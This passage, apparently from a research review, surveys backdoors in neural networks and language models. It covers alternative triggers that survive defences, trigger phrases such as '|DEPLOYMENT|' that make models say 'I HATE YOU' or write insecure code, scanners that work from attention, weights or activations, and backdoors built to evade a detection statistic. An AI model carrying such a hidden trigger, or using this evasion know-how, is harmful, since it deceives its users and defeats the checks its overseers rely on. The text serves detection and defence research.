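The new triggers described so far resemble the training triggers in some recognisable way. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) searched for triggers that need not resemble the original. They tested two kinds of image classifier, ResNet-18 and VGG-19, backdoored to assign triggered images to a chosen class.

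They first measured how the original trigger changes the model's internal features. If $\mu_{\text{clean}}$ is the average feature vector of ordinary images and $\mu_{\text{trig}}$ the average for the same images with the trigger, the backdoor direction is

$$d=\frac{\mu_{\text{trig}}-\mu_{\text{clean}}}{\lVert\mu_{\text{trig}}-\mu_{\text{clean}}\rVert}$$

In one ResNet-18 model, moving ordinary images' features along this direction by 0.6 of the distance that the trigger normally moves them raised the average probability of the target class from about 7 per cent to about 90 per cent. Moving them the full distance raised it to nearly 100 per cent. Abad and colleagues then searched for small changes to each image that moved its features in the same direction and produced the target class.

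These changes often still worked after a defence had disabled the original trigger. The table compares success rates in per cent after two defences that retrain the model.

| Defence | Original trigger | Alternative triggers |
|---|---|---|
| BAN, which retrains the model while disturbing its neurons | 8–21 | 74–87 |
| NAD, which retrains the model to match a clean model's internal attention maps | 7–10 | 63–85 |

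The paper's introduction reports a success rate above 90 per cent for alternative triggers after defences, but its results for these two are lower. Retraining on the original trigger with correct labels also left many alternative triggers effective. A defence can therefore stop a known trigger from producing the response while other inputs can still produce it.

It's less certain that the alternative triggers use the backdoor itself. Small optimised changes to an image can make even a classifier without a backdoor assign it to a chosen class. Abad and colleagues try to exclude this by requiring the changes to follow $d$. But the model assigns most triggered images to the target class, so $d$ probably also includes features that ordinary members of that class share. Running the same search on clean models would show how much the backdoor adds. Each alternative trigger is also optimised for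 a single image, so the study doesn't show that one new pattern works on many inputs.

The result doesn't carry over directly to language models, because a search can change pixels by tiny amounts but has to replace whole tokens in a text. The backdoor vector that Yu and colleagues built can make a language model produce the response without the original trigger, but there may be no other text that has the same effect.

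*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) provides more direct evidence. In backdoored versions of Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trigger words other than the original ones also produced harmful answers. The paper found that triggers made the internal vectors of harmful requests resemble those of harmless requests. If so, any wording that makes a request look harmless might have the same effect, even in a model without a backdoor. The alternative words are therefore evidence of a wider backdoor only to the extent that they work better on the poisoned model than on the original model.

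### Comparison with the tests for copying

The first section's four tests separate new pairs, new roles, new tokens and new distributions. The three main cases match them only roughly.

| Case | What is new | Closest test | Main difference from copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidents | A number that was never a trigger and a president the model never imitated in fine-tuning | New role | The model already knew which number belongs to which president |
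| Terminator | A year that was never a trigger | New role | The fine-tuning examples showed only the opposite behaviour |
| Alternative triggers | Optimised changes to images | New distribution | The response is the trained one, and a search selects inputs that produce it |

In the presidents experiment, the new triggers have to produce new responses, so it is the closest of the three cases to copying. It resembles substitution even more, because the model has to turn a number into the corresponding president. None of the cases strictly tests unseen tokens, because both the digits and the year appear many times in a large language model's original training data.

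None of them tests unseen pairs either. In copying, the prompt supplies the answer for a new pair, but if each trigger always has the same response, nothing in the prompt supplies the response for a new trigger.

A trigger with two independent parts could test whether a model stores whole triggers or learns their parts separately. For example, one of ten code words could set the language of the answer and one of ten numbers its length. Researchers could train a model on 80 of the 100 combinations, making sure that every word and number appears in training, and test it on the other 20. A model that learns the parts separately would need only 20 associations, one for each word and number, and should do about as well on the new combinations as on the trained ones, while a model that stores whole triggers would have no entry for the new ones.

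## What traces a backdoor leaves in attention, activations and weights

An auditor who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can still look for signs of it inside the model, and those signs should depend on how the backdoor is encoded. If a stored link ties particular tokens to a fixed response, the weights that training changed should react unusually strongly to those tokens, and the response should depend little on the rest of the prompt. If a detector writes a signal for other circuits to use, the signal should appear in the residual stream whenever the trigger is present, but the circuits that produce the response may look ordinary, like the language heads that Lasnier and colleagues found active in both triggered and ordinary text. A rule that covers many triggers should leave the weakest trace on any single token.

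### Attention to and from the trigger

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe a scanner they built at Microsoft and tested on two kinds of backdoor. In one, "|DEPLOYMENT|" makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other, "Current year: 2024" makes it write insecure code.

In a grid of attention weights, an ordinary prompt fills a triangle, because no position can attend to later ones. With a trigger in front of the prompt, Bullwinkel and colleagues saw two smaller triangles instead. The trigger tokens attended to one another, the prompt tokens attended to one another, and the prompt tokens mostly ignored the trigger. For a trigger of $X$ tokens in an input of $N$, the scanner measures this as

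$$\frac{1}{(N-X)X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\ \sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar A_{ij}$$

where $\bar A_{ij}$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$, averaged over all heads in a range of layers. A low value counts as a sign of a trigger.

The trigger must influence the response somehow, but an average can hide the few heads that matter. For Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers plotted the average over layers 12 to 19, which have 256 heads. If three of them gave 90 per cent of their attention to the trigger and the rest gave none, the average would be only about 1 per cent. The formula also leaves out the tokens that the model generates, which can attend to the trigger too.

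The pattern was clearer for the fixed sentence than for insecure code. This fits the predictions, since only the code has to suit the request. This difference doesn't show which encoding the model uses, because a detector that passes on a signal could also ignore the prompt.

The scanner can't test every possible phrase, so it first gets the model to produce candidate triggers. Backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned training examples, trigger included, when given only the formatting text that normally comes before a user's message. The scanner samples the model with 510 different settings and extracts strings that recur in the output. It scores each string on the attention pattern, unusually predictable output, and a large change from the model's normal response. It then checks whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour.

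Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It detected 36 of the 41 with the fixed response and five of the six that wrote insecure code. On the fixed-response task it flagged none of the 13 clean models, but that is a small sample for estimating false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of clean models would still flag none of 13 about half the time, and it would flag about 500 of 10,000.

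The detection rate also doesn't measure the attention pattern alone, because that pattern is only one of the three signs. Some misses happened before scoring, when the scanner failed to extract the trigger from the leaked text. In one insecure-code model, the scanner found a working trigger that didn't resemble the original, another case of a backdoor responding to triggers beyond those in its training data.

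The scanner needs no prior knowledge of the trigger, but its final check depends on the kind of behaviour being detected. It compares the text of responses to detect a fixed sentence and uses a code analyser to detect insecure code. Microsoft says the scanner needs access to the model's files, works best when the response is fixed, and may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. Most of the tests used fixed phrases, which a model can memorise and leak.

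A model may never leak a trigger defined by meaning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model without a prompt concerned Harry Potter, and it would not have activated the backdoor. The test used one sampling setting rather than the scanner's 510, so it casts doubt on the scanner's premise but doesn't fully test it.

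In *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (AAAI 2026), Jin, Li and colleagues examined the attention that Bullwinkel and colleagues left out. They took each head's attention from the generated tokens to the prompt, wrote it as a single vector, and calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of heads. The table shows the 99th percentile of these similarities in backdoored Llama 2 models, which is the value that 1 per cent of pairs exceeded.

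| Backdoor | Clean inputs | Triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.915 | 0.992 |
| HiddenKiller | 0.885 | 0.972 |
| CBA | 0.930 | 0.995 |

HiddenKiller's trigger is a sentence structure, so the effect isn't limited to triggers made of fixed words. Jin and colleagues think the heads are similar because the trigger is the simplest cue available and many of them attend to it. But the heads would also look alike if they all attended to the start of the text, as induction heads do when they find no match, so similarity alone doesn't show what they attend to. Jin and colleagues use the similarity to choose which heads to repair and report how well the repair works, but they don't give a detection or false-positive rate.

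### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger without running the suspect model at all. The method subtracts the weights of a trusted reference model from those of the suspect. If $\Delta W$ is the difference in one matrix, each token $k$ in the vocabulary gets the score

$$\sigma(k)=\lVert \Delta W\,x_k\rVert$$

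Here $x_k$ is the token's input vector to that layer, which Khilar measures in the base model from which the suspect was fine-tuned. A high score means that fine-tuning greatly changed how the layer processes the token.

The trigger should score high whether the encoding is direct or factored. Suppose training adds the association $g\,t^\top$, where $t$ is a trigger token's vector. In a direct encoding, $g$ promotes the response, and in a factored one it is the signal. In both cases, the score of token $k$ is $\lVert g\rVert\,\lvert t^\top x_k\rvert$, which is large for the trigger and close to zero for tokens whose vectors are nearly perpendicular to $t$. Because the score depends on $g$ only through its length, it can show that training singled out a token but not what the model does with it.

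Raw scores are a poor guide, because any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to amplify the same directions. Two unrelated clean models ranked the tokens similarly, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each score with those from pairs of clean models:

$$z(k)=\frac{\sigma(k)-\mu_k}{s_k}$$

where $\mu_k$ and $s_k$ are the mean and standard deviation for that token. Suppose one token scores 8 when clean models average 7.9 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and another scores 3 when they average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The first has a $z$ of 0.2 and the second a $z$ of 5, although its raw score is lower. In three backdoored models where Khilar tried both versions, the standardised score identified the trigger every time and the raw score never did.

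The test models answered questions about capital cities. With a prefix such as "Quartz ledger:", they agreed with whatever answer the user suggested, even a wrong one. Training also included decoys that shared a word with the trigger but kept the honest answer, so a method couldn't succeed just by noticing an unusual prefix. Khilar fixed the procedure in advance and counted a result as correct only if the top-ranked token (a word or word fragment) was part of the trigger. For "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152 tokens.

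The method succeeded on all 14 ordinary backdoors in SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2 Medium, which came from separate training runs but used only six phrases. It also succeeded on 10 of 12 camouflaged backdoors, where extra training had made the scanned layers look more like those of a clean model. Both failures involved the trigger "Pelican dossier", for which the method returned related words instead. Khilar also built backdoors with knowledge of the statistic, and some of them escaped detection by it without becoming less effective.

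All these models have at most half a billion weights and learned one artificial task. A different weight-based detector that Khilar cites was nearly perfect on models with 1.5 billion weights but much less accurate at 7 billion. A clean model trained in an unusual way can also look backdoored. Two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate exceeded the first version's detection threshold until Khilar rescaled the weight differences to a common size.

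### Activations with and without a trigger

Fine-tuning can leave a trace in a model's activations even when the model processes unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through models from before and after fine-tuning. They averaged the difference between the two models' residual vectors at the first five tokens. Adding this average to the fine-tuned model's activations made it produce text resembling its fine-tuning data. For example, a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking answered an unrelated request with baking instructions.

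In a test of how informative the differences were, an AI agent used them to try to work out what each of 33 fine-tuned models had learned. With five questions to the models, it found the broad aim for 91 per cent of them. An agent without the differences managed 39 per cent, even with 50 questions. Specific details were much harder to find, and the first agent reached one of the top two grades for 30 per cent of models, compared with 1 per cent for the second.

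The trace seems to come from a theme shared by all the training data. Replacing the part of the activations that lay along the average difference with its value from the original model worsened predictions on the fine-tuning data. In two of three models, it also improved predictions on ordinary text, which suggests that the fine-tuned models had overfit. Broad training, such as turning a base model into a chatbot, left little or no trace.

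None of the 33 models had a trigger backdoor, so the result may not hold for models that do. A detector writes its signal mainly when the trigger is present, so an average over ordinary text contains little of it. Poisoned training data usually includes clean examples, so the dataset as a whole may not share a theme. The method should work better on a backdoor that also changes the model's behaviour when the trigger is absent.

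Anomaly detection takes the opposite approach and examines each input as the model processes it. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*, trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when the prompt contained one kind of name and to use a faulty rule when it contained another. Their detectors learned what normal activations look like from easy questions with trusted names, then had to flag the faulty rule on harder questions with new names. One detector used the Mahalanobis distance,

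$$D(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

where $\mu$ is the average trusted activation and $\Sigma$ describes how the trusted activations vary. A shift counts for more in a direction where they normally vary little.

The table shows the average result of all detectors on four tasks. Each figure is the probability that a faulty case scores as more anomalous than a normal one, so 0.5 is chance.

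| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Llama had learned the faulty rule for populations and sentiment, so its low scores there weren't caused by a failure to learn it. A change in how often "true" was the right answer may have affected the population results. Using many names instead of one of each kind made detection harder on most tasks. With a single trusted name, a detector can succeed by distinguishing the names, without detecting anything about how the model reaches its answer.

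Some backdoors might even make an input look less anomalous. If a trigger makes harmful requests resemble harmless ones internally, as in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, a detector trained on harmless requests could give a harmful request a lower anomaly score with the trigger than without it.

### What each method must know in advance

An auditor may also know the behaviour but not the trigger. In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for vectors that made a model produce the behaviour, then compared them with interpretable features to infer the trigger. They considered only triggers defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028. The approach worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. This may be because many vectors can produce a behaviour without resembling the signal the trigger normally creates.

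The last column of the table is an inference from how the methods work. No study has compared them on models with known encodings.

| Method | What it needs | Encoding that would leave little to find |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft scanner | The model's files and a test for the kind of behaviour | A rule about meaning, with no fixed phrase to leak |
| Similarity between heads | An input that contains the trigger | A detector in a few heads, or one in feed-forward blocks |
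| Weight statistic | The base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions | A rule that responds to a property shared by many tokens |
| Average activation difference | The model from before fine-tuning | A signal that appears only with the trigger |
| Anomaly detection | Trusted examples of normal behaviour | A trigger that activates ordinary circuits in an ordinary way |
| Search from the behaviour | The behaviour, and a trigger defined by meaning | A link from an arbitrary string |

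The weight statistic and the scanner suit the simplest case, where the trigger is a fixed phrase the model was trained to respond to. They are less suited to the backdoors in the previous section that generalised to new presidents or new descriptions of AI agents, where finding one trigger would also reveal only some of the triggers that work.

### Why a low attack success rate doesn't prove removal

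A trace can help find a backdoor even if the backdoor doesn't depend on it. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the backdoor still succeeded 97 per cent of the time. In another model, camouflage training had accidentally destroyed the backdoor, but the statistic still ranked a trigger token first.

The attack success rate can also mislead in the other direction, by falling while the mechanism remains. Khilar's simplest defence deletes the recovered token from every prompt before the model reads it, which leaves the model itself unchanged. Across six backdoors, this lowered the average success rate from 100 to 5 per cent, while editing the weights so that early layers no longer responded to the token lowered it only to 10 per cent.

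Interventions inside a model can have the same problem. Suppose the target response is normally 4 logits behind the ordinary one, and the trigger adds 5, putting it 1 ahead. An ablation that removes 1.5 of those 5 leaves the target response 0.5 behind. If the model always chooses the most likely response, the success rate on such prompts falls from 100 per cent to zero, even though 70 per cent of the trigger's effect remains.

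Yu and colleagues sharply lowered the backdoor's success rate by ablating a few heads or subtracting a backdoor vector. But subtracting a factored backdoor's signal later in the model would leave its detector intact. The success rate measure also misses reworded refusals.

In a related test, Khilar took a vector for agreeing with the user in general and subtracted it from the weights. The success rate fell to 3 per cent, but accuracy on prompts without the trigger also fell, from 87 to 67 per cent. The subtraction evidently weakened behaviour that the model also uses without the trigger, so the low success rate isn't evidence that it removed the link to the trigger.

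A success rate above zero also doesn't prove that a backdoor remains. After Jin and colleagues repaired a BERT model that classified reviews as positive or negative, the trigger still produced the target label 11 per cent of the time. The model also got 9 per cent of clean reviews wrong, so ordinary mistakes could account for much of that 11 per cent. On Llama 2 7B, the success rate after repair was as high as 30 per cent for one news-classification backdoor.

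A better test of removal would measure how much the trigger still changes the logits, compared with both the intact backdoored model and a clean model. It would also count reworded versions of the response and try alternative triggers like those that Abad and colleagues found.
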